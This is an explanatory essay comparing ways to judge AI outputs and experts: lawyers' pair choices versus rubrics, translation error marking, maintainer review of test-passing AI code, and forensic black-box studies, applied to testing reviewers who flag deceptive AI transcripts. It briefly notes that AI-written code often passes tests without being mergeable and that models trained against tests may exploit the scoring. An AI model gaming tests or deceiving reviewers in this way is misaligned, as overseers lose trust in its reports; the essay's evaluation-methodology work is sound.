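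Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the outputs. It was instructed to produce work that was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. It produced 50 versions at each level for each task, so two lawyers on the same task rarely saw the same texts.

For each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one from each level, and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs, without ties. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They had a median of 10 years' experience and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

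| | Choosing between pairs | Rubric | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the output meant to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

(For the rubric, a "single judgement" is a comparison of two totals from the same lawyer, with ties counted as half right.)

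One lawyer's choice between two outputs therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.0, and one lawyer's pair of rubric scores has a ratio of about 1.2, so neither is strong evidence.

The time saved by choosing between pairs instead of scoring with a rubric depends on how many outputs there are to rank. Three outputs make only three pairs, and choosing took well under half as long as scoring. At the same speeds, judging all 15 pairs from six outputs would take about as long as scoring the six, and judging all 45 pairs from ten outputs would take nearly twice as long as scoring the ten. A team can avoid this by having people judge only a sample of the pairs.

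### From one lawyer to seventeen

The two accuracy measures give very different impressions of the gap because the rank correlation pools all participants' answers. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels. Yang and colleagues combined their choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength and uses the difference in strength to calculate the chance that one level beats another.

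Pooling people's judgements can make them much more accurate. If 17 people are each right two times in three and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 92% of the time. If each is right only 54.2% of the time, their majority is right about 64% of the time. The actual results were close to these figures. The pooled choices put the levels in the right order in 82 of 90 cases (three pairs of levels in each of 30 tasks), or 91%. The average rubric scores did so in 51 of 90, or 57%.

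The correlation also moves in large steps because there are only three levels to rank. A task scores 1 if the order is perfect and 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, so a few more mistakes lower the average a lot.

The lawyers' mistakes seem to have been mostly unrelated. Two lawyers who were each right 66.9% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on 55.7% of comparisons, and Yang and colleagues report 55.3% agreement. Reading different versions of the outputs probably helped keep the lawyers' mistakes unrelated.

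The 66.9% figure applies to a firm that asks one lawyer to pick the better of two drafts. A benchmark that collects a dozen or more opinions on each comparison can expect something closer to the pooled result. Adding lawyers wouldn't necessarily fix the rubric's results, because averaging doesn't remove errors built into its criteria. Pooling also doesn't remove a bias the lawyers share towards something other than quality.

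### Longer or better?

One such lean could be towards length. The outputs meant to be better were also longer, and the typical "excellent" one had about twice as many words as the typical "intermediate" one. Someone who always picked the longer text would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. They kept each excellent output and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs. They preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% when it was the longer one.

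To divide the original advantage between length and everything else, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

- before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Here L is the part associated with length and Q is the rest. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length is associated with about 66% of the 20.3 points above chance. With lengths balanced, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent output about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough. The share not associated with length is about 34%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 57%.

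This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, since a memo three times as long may be better because it covers more of the client's problems. In that case, the model's estimate of the length effect wrongly includes some real quality. If Claude padded the new version to reach its word target, the error is in the opposite direction. The original data don't look like a simple preference for length, because the lawyers favoured the better output about as often when the two outputs differed by a few hundred words (64.0%) as when they differed by a thousand or more (65.7%).

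Nobody scored the lengthened outputs with the rubric, so we don't know how much of the gap between the two methods would remain if lengths were balanced. The 57% is not far above the rubric's 54.2%, but length may have helped the rubric scores too. I would put much less weight on the headline gap until someone runs both methods on outputs of equal length.

### Why the rubric scores said so little

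When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons between outputs at different quality levels were ties. For instance, two memos might both earn the point for mentioning a filing deadline, although only one explains what happens if the client misses it. When the scores differed, the better output was only slightly more likely to score higher. Excellent outputs scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%.

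The rubrics did measure some of the qualities that the prompts had varied. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities, but most of those items concerned completeness. Depth and nuance had much less influence on the totals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of rubrics might have done better.

Deductions can cancel a real difference between outputs, as they did when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the same work with the same rubrics. The points it awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate outputs to 10.3 for excellent ones, but its deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 3.0, so the excellent outputs had slightly lower totals. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks in which excellent outputs outscored intermediate ones from 37% to 83%, but it made little difference to that share when lawyers did the scoring.

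GPT-5.4's deductions may have been right. Longer answers give a writer more chances to be wrong, and each output was labelled by the quality its prompt asked for, which the model may not have delivered. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the quality levels close so that the choices wouldn't be too easy. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic, but when GPT-5.4 was used to check that the levels were distinguishable, it preferred the excellent output to the good one only 69 times in 100. Some of the lawyers' "errors" may therefore be correct judgements of outputs that were worse than their labels.

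### The senior lawyers

The results by experience are awkward for anyone who hoped that pair choices would bring out what senior lawyers know:

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Right by choosing | Right by rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

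Choosing was the better method in every group, but its lead was smallest among the most senior lawyers, at about 5 points. A choice has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 if the lawyer has 4 to 7 years' experience, and about 1.3 if the lawyer has 20 years or more.

Yang and colleagues suggest that pair choices may have succeeded because comparing two texts is easier than scoring one, or because the lawyers recognised qualities that no rubric listed. If recognising unlisted qualities were the main reason, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from dropping the rubric. They gained the least, which fits the first explanation better.

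This doesn't show that the senior lawyers were worse judges. They may have disliked long memos, which the answer key would almost always count as an error. With only seven people in the top group, one or two unusual lawyers could also have moved the figure. Comparing senior and junior lawyers on the length-reversed pairs would help settle this.

### Two differences at once

Choosing between pairs differs from rubric scoring in two ways: it's relative, and it has no written criteria. JudgmentBench covers two of the four possible combinations:

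| | With written criteria | Without written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One output at a time | Tested (rubric) | Not tested |
| Two outputs side by side | Not tested | Tested (pair choice) |

The experiment doesn't show whether the lawyers did better because they were comparing memos or because they weren't given criteria. A third group that gave each memo an overall mark out of ten, without a rubric, would have shown how much the criteria matter. A fourth that chose between pairs using the rubric would have shown how much the comparison matters. Zhang and colleagues' two annotators compared pairs using rubrics and did very well when the rubrics were good, so criteria don't necessarily make comparisons less accurate.

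Rubric scoring also requires graders to answer many small questions and add up the results, which may itself reduce accuracy. It apparently does when the graders are language models. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways of grading on four sets of expert-graded answers. Models were most accurate when they applied one whole rubric, and consistently less accurate when the rubric was split into separate criteria. This may not be true of human graders.

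### Translators who mark errors

Research on machine translation offers some evidence on one of the missing combinations. The organisers of WMT, the field's annual competition, had long relied on a single overall score for each sentence, often from crowdworkers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) instead had professional translators mark every error. For each error, the translator highlighted the words, picked a category such as accuracy or fluency, and rated the severity. A major error counted for 5 penalty points, a minor one for 1, and a small punctuation error for 0.1.

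A separate group of professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6 for overall quality, one at a time, and so did a group of crowdworkers. The scale had short descriptions of its main levels, so it wasn't completely unstructured, but it listed no errors to look for. Each set of ten "systems" included translations by people. Their ranks among the ten were:

| Human translation | WMT's own rating | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error marking |
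|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Across the 20 places in the two rankings, the only differences were one swap between neighbours and one tie. The crowdworkers used the same 0–6 scale as the professionals but produced a noticeably different order. For ranking these systems, who judged mattered more than whether they had a list of errors.

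This is some evidence that written criteria as such don't explain the lawyers' poor rubric results. However, Freitag and colleagues used thousands of sentences, which would average out most of the noise in individual ratings. Nobody had crowdworkers mark errors, so we can't tell whether the error list would have brought them closer to the professionals. The study also lacked an independent answer key. Freitag and colleagues judged the other methods against error marking, and that human translations should rank first is only a reasonable assumption.

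Error marking did show where the machines fell short. In Chinese–English, the best human translation lost 0.74 points per segment to minor errors and the best machine translation lost 0.79. They lost 2.71 and 4.26 to major errors. A developer who saw only the overall ratings, 4.34 and 4.03 out of 6, wouldn't know that major errors accounted for nearly all of the gap.

Error marking became a common standard for later WMT work on automatic scoring. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English in Freitag's data, which is better than under other protocols but far from perfect. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compares three methods: error marking on one translation at a time, error marking on two side by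 side, and a simpler side-by-side ranking. This design separates factors that JudgmentBench combines. The paper estimates that the simple ranking costs about a third less than ordinary error marking.

### What a total can hide

Error marking was informative because Freitag and colleagues could see what made up the total. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows how misleading a rubric total can be when nobody checks this. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays in Korean on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. School students wrote six of the essays, and four language models wrote the other 24. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44.

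Two formal criteria, correct spelling and a suitably formal register, accounted for 44.7% of that lead. The models' essays received the maximum score for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The students had the highest average scores for creative content (4.44, compared with 0.56 to 2.78 for the four models) and for natural Korean phrasing, and tied with the best model for creative expression.

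The total score also obscured how little the three readers agreed on creativity and natural phrasing. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the total was 0.605 for one reader and 0.821 for the average of three, but the single-reader ICCs for creativity and natural phrasing ranged from 0.091 to 0.185. The students' higher creativity scores are therefore weak evidence that their essays were more creative, though the high agreement on the total doesn't support the opposite conclusion.

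The points depend heavily on who designed the rubric. Half of the 100 points went to expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the national framework the readers started from, and nobody had validated the new version. Two student essays at each school level are too few to show much about students in general. The readers had also helped to write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier batch of essays, and they guessed each author while scoring, so their guesses may have influenced the marks. The main lesson, that very different essays can get the same total, is a matter of arithmetic and isn't affected by these problems.

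### Code that passes its tests

In software, the most rigid written criterion is an automated test, which runs the code and reports a pass or a fail. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared such tests with human review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job properly.

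The reviewers worked from a list of five kinds of failure, any one of which was enough to reject a submission. The study therefore compared a narrow set of criteria with a broader, strict one. METR estimated that the four submissions needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, so they were unfinished but still useful.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closer to testing experienced overall judgement. Four active *maintainers*, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The changes attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that relies on tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR asked them to review as they normally would, accept each change or ask for more work, and give their main reason.

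The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores still averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

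The 68% acceptance rate shows how far a verdict can depend on the reviewer and the day. The same maintainers rated about 85% of the human solutions as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so many rejections were probably over minor problems. The correction is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 solutions. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected score in the 34% example between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

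We can estimate how strong a maintainer's verdict is as evidence by treating the merged human code as good and AI code that failed the tests as bad. The maintainers reviewed failed code for 27 tasks and found an acceptable change for only one. An acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of about 18 in favour of good code (0.68 ÷ 0.037), and a rejection has a ratio of about 0.33. An acceptance is therefore much stronger evidence than a rejection, although the 18 depends on a single case and code that fails its tests is easier to reject than code that passes.

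Hiding the author from the maintainers was important. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers were less willing to accept a change that had passed its automatic checks if an AI had written it. For changes that only reorganised existing code, 146 developers rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The survey somewhat overstates the effect because the AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently. There was no sign that experience in reviewing code reduced the effect.

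Developers' decisions to merge code aren't a reliable measure of its quality either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it examined, including many that introduced new warnings from code-checking tools. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests can have the opposite problem, because tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions.

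Tests check whether code produces the expected results, while maintainers also care whether colleagues can read and maintain it, so I don't think the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements shows that either is simply the better judge. The size of the gap may also have changed, since the newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which improved on the previous Claude mainly in code quality.

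### Ranking, diagnosis, audit and training

Comparative judgement is a good way to rank a small number of outputs when several people can judge each pair and the outputs are of similar length. It doesn't show whether any of them is good enough, because the better of two unsafe replies is still unsafe. A team that wants to label transcripts as deceptive or safe therefore has to judge each one against a standard, or include in the comparison one that is already known to be barely acceptable.

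Error marking is useful for diagnosis because it shows a developer which mistakes to fix and how much each kind lowers quality. It needs people who can recognise the errors, and it works best when quality mostly means the absence of mistakes. It therefore suits translation, where a professional can point to what is wrong, better than legal argument, which can be free of errors and still fail to persuade.

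For an audit, scores on separate criteria are the most useful record. Park and Han could break down the 18.35 points only because the readers had scored each criterion, and an outsider who thinks spelling deserves less weight can recalculate the result. That recalculation would be impossible if the readers had only chosen between essays, or if only the rubric total had been published.

Training is harder to judge from these studies, since none of them trained a model on its labels. A reward model trained on the lawyers' choices might favour longer memos, and a model trained against it would then write longer ones. With a rubric, the risk is different. Nearly two-thirds of the points that the models' Korean essays lost were for creativity, so a model trained on that rubric would have most to gain on criteria where the readers hardly agreed. METR warns that training against automated tests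 may encourage models to exploit the scoring, and may not make them more useful in practice. Yang and colleagues cite work in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on preferences, so the method that ranks outputs best won't necessarily train the best model.

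## How is claimed expertise checked against measured error rates?

A company that hires someone to judge AI transcripts usually sees her CV and references but not her error rates. Patients and jurors have the same problem with doctors and expert witnesses. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked whether someone who can't judge a question herself can still have good reason to trust one expert over another. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

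### What an outsider can see

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a layperson, because only a specialist can check most of the premises. A layperson can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He puts much less trust in quick, smooth answers, which a coached witness can also give.

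Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap isn't necessarily bias, since companies may mostly pay for research on drugs they expect to do well. Still, when a source almost never reaches unfavourable conclusions, readers can't learn much from the lack of one.

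Agreement from other experts seems more promising, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. If one expert has already endorsed a claim, a second expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

chance that the second endorses it if the first is right ÷ chance that the second endorses it if the first is wrong

A guru's follower endorses whatever the guru says, so the chance of agreement is 100% whether the guru is right or wrong, and the ratio of the two chances is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a colleague who agrees with the first expert 80% of the time, regardless of whether that expert is right. Agreement from any number of such colleagues adds no evidence. A second expert's agreement supports the first opinion only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

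Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established members of a field certify trainees who have learned the methods and beliefs those members consider fundamental. A certificate shows that the trainee learned the field's methods, but it is good evidence of skill only if those methods work.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, but a layperson who doesn't know the answers needs some way to tell whether an expert got them right. He points out that a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. Only an astronomer can say today whether the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A layperson can therefore check an astronomer's past predictions without learning astronomy. Experts with proven records can then vouch for the people they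 train. Goldman admits that laypeople can seldom get these records, and some questions never become easy to answer. For example, if a transcript leaves an AI agent's motive unclear, waiting won't make it clearer.

Some philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up the problem, though it agrees with Goldman that laypeople have little hope of settling such questions themselves. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* goes further, arguing that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. That claim is too broad, because weather forecasters do well, but it is a fair warning about fields where nobody has checked how accurate the experts are.

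### Reputation and accuracy

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts' opinions of one another predict who will be right. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as public health, biosecurity and frog biology. The participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and each other to do on test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions with known answers and, in most cases, discussed their estimates before answering again.

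Participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. Their ratings of their own expertise correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, although in some workshops people had heard only a one-minute introduction from each colleague. People with more years of experience got higher ratings, but the ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop, before or after discussion.

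Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, and their data suggest that it probably carries some information, but very little. Higher-rated people were closer to the truth in four of the six workshops before discussion and in five afterwards. The average correlation between status and accuracy, with larger workshops given more weight, was about 0.18 both times. At that strength, the higher-rated of two random participants would be more accurate about 56% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. So small a correlation would not be significant in a workshop of 20 people, where the threshold is about 0.44. A handful of questions also measures accuracy poorly, which weakens any correlation with it.

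### Length of service at the passport office

Passport officers compare faces with photographs every working day. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 of them at their own desks in Sydney. Students walked up with ID cards, and each officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photo on the screen showed the student in front of them. Neither the officer nor the student knew whether the photo was genuine.

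The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. A rejection therefore multiplied the odds of fraud by about 14, and an acceptance divided them by about seven. Both decisions are useful evidence, but the test was easy. The photos were only days old, and the researchers had to pick each impostor from a small, varied group of students, whereas a real fraudster can look for a passport belonging to someone who resembles him.

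The officers had served for eight and a half years on average, and some for more than twenty. Length of service did not predict accuracy in this test or in either of two others. In one, 27 officers and 38 untrained students compared recent photographs with older ones. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly overall, though the officers took much longer. In the other, a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79.2%, compared with a general population average of 81.3%.

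White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely hear whether they were right. They also found that individual scores ranged from below 70% to 100%. An employer could therefore improve accuracy considerably by testing applicants and hiring the best, but would gain little by preferring those with long service. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* similarly reports that passport officers who check an average of 60 lists of possible matches a day were no better at it than untrained students.

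### One mistake in eleven million

Forensic examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect and say whether both came from the same source. Courts long accepted their word on the strength of training and experience. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), challenged this practice. It reports that a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that its error rate was one in 11 million. He reasoned that the FBI had made 11 million identifications over 11 years and knew of one mistake, which assumes that every mistake had come to light.

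Error rates can't be measured from casework, and examiners can't learn from their mistakes there, because nobody knows the right answers. PCAST concluded that experience cannot establish that a method of comparison works, and nor can certificates, professional consensus or standardised protocols. Neither the reviewer with ten years' experience nor the rater with three written conditions has shown how often she is wrong.

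If a method depends on human judgement, PCAST wants a *black-box study*, in which many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, explains that such a study measures examiners' accuracy without examining how they reached their conclusions. Researchers can therefore use it to test examiners who rely on hunches as well as those who follow a checklist.

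The best-known black-box study tested fingerprint examiners and appeared in 2011. Its false positive rate was 0.1%, and examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true matches. Its newest successor is by Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. They took the comparison prints from searches of the FBI's current database, which is so large that it can turn up very similar prints from the wrong person. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, describe the design. Each of 156 examiners received 100 pairs of prints, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different people, without knowing the proportion. They gave 14,224 answers:

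| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different people | Likelihood ratio for "same finger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% | about 310 |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% | 0.06 |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% | 1.4 |
| Print has no value | 15.8% | 17.2% | 0.9 |

A ratio of 310 is far higher than that of any single human judge so far, though it is approximate because the 0.2% is rounded. It is also an average over examiners with very different error rates. One examiner made most of the roughly 23 false identifications, which means at least a dozen or so errors on 80 pairs from different people. A false positive rate of about 15% would give this examiner's identifications a likelihood ratio of only about 4, assuming average sensitivity. For everybody else the ratio would be over 600. A court that hears only the average therefore learns little about the examiner who is testifying.

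*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* shows the same pattern among 173 people who compared bullets and cartridge cases. The false positive rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, but about four in five examiners made no errors on either. For this reason, PCAST wants each examiner tested as well as the method.

Fingerprint examiners also don't always repeat their own decisions. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners on some of the same fingerprint pairs after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. When they changed a decision, they mostly changed it to "inconclusive".

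### Is "inconclusive" an error?

The error rates in the 2025 study depend heavily on what one does with the inconclusive answers:

| Treatment | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every answer, and treat only wrong conclusions as errors | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Count only identifications and exclusions | about 0.3% | 6.3% |
| Also count "inconclusive" as an error, leaving out prints of no value | 15.8% | 25.7% |

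Critics of the lower figures can point out that every pair in the study had a true answer, and an examiner who says "inconclusive" hasn't found it. Examiners can also say "inconclusive" to avoid risk. If they had had to decide, and had wrongly called one in twenty of the inconclusive pairs from different people a match, the false positive rate would have risen from 0.2% to about 0.85%.

The examiners reply that a smudged print may not contain enough detail for anyone to reach a conclusion. "Inconclusive" is then the correct answer, and penalising it would push examiners to guess, sometimes implicating an innocent person. This is a good reply to the 15.8% figure, because an inconclusive answer accuses nobody and a rate that combines it with false identifications is misleading. However, nobody has an independent standard for how much detail is enough. Researchers can compare an examiner's choice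 with what most of her colleagues chose, but that measures agreement, not whether the choice was correct.

The likelihood ratios avoid most of this dispute because "inconclusive" has its own ratio, as "unclear" did for the rater who could give that answer. In this study the ratio for "inconclusive" is 1.4, so that verdict is very weak evidence either way.

But the ratios carry over to real cases only if examiners choose "inconclusive" as often in casework as they do in studies. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* points out that little is known about where examiners set their decision thresholds in casework. An examiner who hears from the police that the suspect has confessed may accept less detail than she would require in a study.

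*Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* examines a related problem, missing answers. If examiners skip the hardest comparisons, the measured error rate comes out too low. In the 2025 study, examiners left about 1,400 of 15,600 assigned comparisons unanswered. They couldn't skip or reorder pairs, so most of the missing answers presumably come from examiners who stopped early. This is less worrying than if they had chosen which comparisons to leave out.

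### What the forensic organisations said

The FBI (2016) objected on the day PCAST published its report, arguing that the report drew general conclusions about all of forensic science and ignored important differences between disciplines. The Justice Department also said that PCAST had overlooked numerous suitable studies. When PCAST asked for them, the department eventually said it had none to add.

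In an addendum, PCAST (2017) discussed the replies of 26 organisations and individuals. Many forensic bodies agreed that black-box tests are valuable but thought that a field could also establish its reliability through research on how features vary, or through examiners' training and experience. None named a method that would do so without testing. A committee responsible for hair comparison conceded that nobody knew the discipline's error rate, but denied that this made it "any less scientific".

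In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had declared indistinguishable under the microscope, and found that 11% of the matches were wrong. This shows that errors had gone unnoticed in casework, but the 11% isn't a false positive rate, because it depends on how many of the pairs really came from the same person.

The fingerprint committee made a better point when it warned that too many black-box studies could draw money away from research on how examiners decide. PCAST agreed, at least for methods that have already passed such tests. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* makes a similar distinction. It credits fingerprint examination with a growing body of research on lifting prints, image quality and statistics, but notes that this research bears less directly on whether the human decision is reliable.

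PCAST overstates its case when it says that, without a measured error rate, an examiner's finding that two samples look alike has no probative value. That would mean a likelihood ratio of 1, but an untested examiner's ratio is unknown and need not be 1. If a reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and her false positive rate is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 50%, the average false positive rate is about 20%, so her flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.20, or about 4. Averaging the three possible ratios (80, 8 and 1.6) would wrongly give about 30. The highest possible error rate contributes most to the average, so an untested reviewer's flag is weak evidence even if she is quite likely to be excellent. A criminal court may be right to treat such evidence as worthless, but a team deciding which transcripts to investigate first can still use it.

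### Building a sound test

Much of what forensic scientists learned carries over to a reviewer of AI transcripts. A team that wanted to know whether its ten-year reviewer can recognise deception could proceed like this:

1. Decide what the label means, and settle the answer key, before she judges anything. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away her mistakes afterwards.
2. Choose items that resemble her real work, including the difficult ones. PCAST notes that success on simple DNA samples doesn't show that an analyst can handle complex mixtures. Likewise, spotting a crude lie about test results doesn't show that she can spot a subtle one.
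3. Include many honest transcripts, and don't let her work out the answers by elimination. Some firearms studies always included the gun that had fired each bullet, so examiners only had to find the closest match. According to PCAST, studies of this kind understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold.
4. Hide the *test items* in her ordinary work. People behave differently when they know that someone is testing them. The US agency responsible for airport security sends weapons through its own checkpoints in luggage for this reason, and by 2016 a forensic laboratory in Houston routinely did something similar with its firearms examiners.
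5. Keep irrelevant information from her, such as which model wrote the transcript, what a colleague thought of it, or how many of the items are deceptive. An international committee found that a wish to confirm an existing suspicion had contributed to a false fingerprint match after a terrorist bombing in Spain.
6. Record every answer, including "unclear", and calculate both error rates for her personally. Test all the reviewers and not just volunteers, because better performers are more likely to volunteer.
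7. Test her again when the material changes. The AI-text expert whose accuracy collapsed when a new model appeared would have passed any test given a month earlier.

PCAST also wants someone with no stake in the result to run the test and publish the items afterwards. The head of the leading American company that sells such tests has said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community". A developer that tests its own reviewers with its own items has the same incentive to keep them easy.

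### What a clean record proves

Suppose the reviewer judges 30 honest transcripts and flags none. Her measured false positive rate is zero, but her true rate could be much higher. If her true rate is *p*, the chance that she flags none of *n* honest transcripts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *n* = 30, that chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches 9.5%. So flagging none of 30 honest transcripts is compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly one in ten.

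| Non-cases judged, with no false positives | Upper 95% limit on the false positive rate | Lowest likelihood ratio of a flag, if sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 8 |
| 150 | 2.0% | about 40 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 80 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 800 |

With no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3 divided by the number of non-cases. A single false alarm in 30 non-cases raises the limit to about 15%.

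By majority vote, Russell and colleagues' five experts correctly judged all 150 human-written articles to be human-written, so the vote's false positive rate on similar articles is probably below 2%. The limits in the table account only for sampling error, not for new material such as the Claude batch, on which one of those experts raised far more false alarms.

Estimating sensitivity also requires enough true cases. A reviewer who catches eight of ten deceptive transcripts might have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Deceptive transcripts are usually harder to collect than honest ones, so the sensitivity estimate is often the less precise of the two figures.

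Pooling many people's answers doesn't solve the problem either. The fingerprint study contains more than 11,000 judgements of non-matching prints, but one person made most of the errors, and the measured false positive rate would have been much lower without that person. The rate is therefore less precise than it would be if the 11,000 judgements were independent, and the sample size for estimating how much examiners vary is only 156, the number of examiners.

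### Weighting experts by their scores

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, went further and turned test results into weights. In his *classical model*, experts estimate uncertain quantities, such as how fast a disease will spread. They also answer test questions from the same field whose answers the organiser knows. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

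Her three numbers create four ranges. If her probabilities are accurate, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The model measures how far her results depart from that pattern:

mismatch = 2*N* × the sum, over the four ranges, of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a range, and *p* is the share that should have. Her *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her weight is her calibration score multiplied by an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. If her calibration score is below a chosen cut-off, her weight is zero.

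Suppose two invented experts each answer ten questions. For the first, the true value falls five times in each of the two middle ranges, so her mismatch is 2.1 and her calibration score is 0.55. The second gives narrow ranges, and the true value falls outside them six times, three on each side, so his mismatch is 15 and his calibration score is about 0.002. Even if his information score is three times hers, he gets only about 1% of the total weight. The model therefore gives little weight to an expert who is confident and precise but often wrong, even though an audience might well prefer him.

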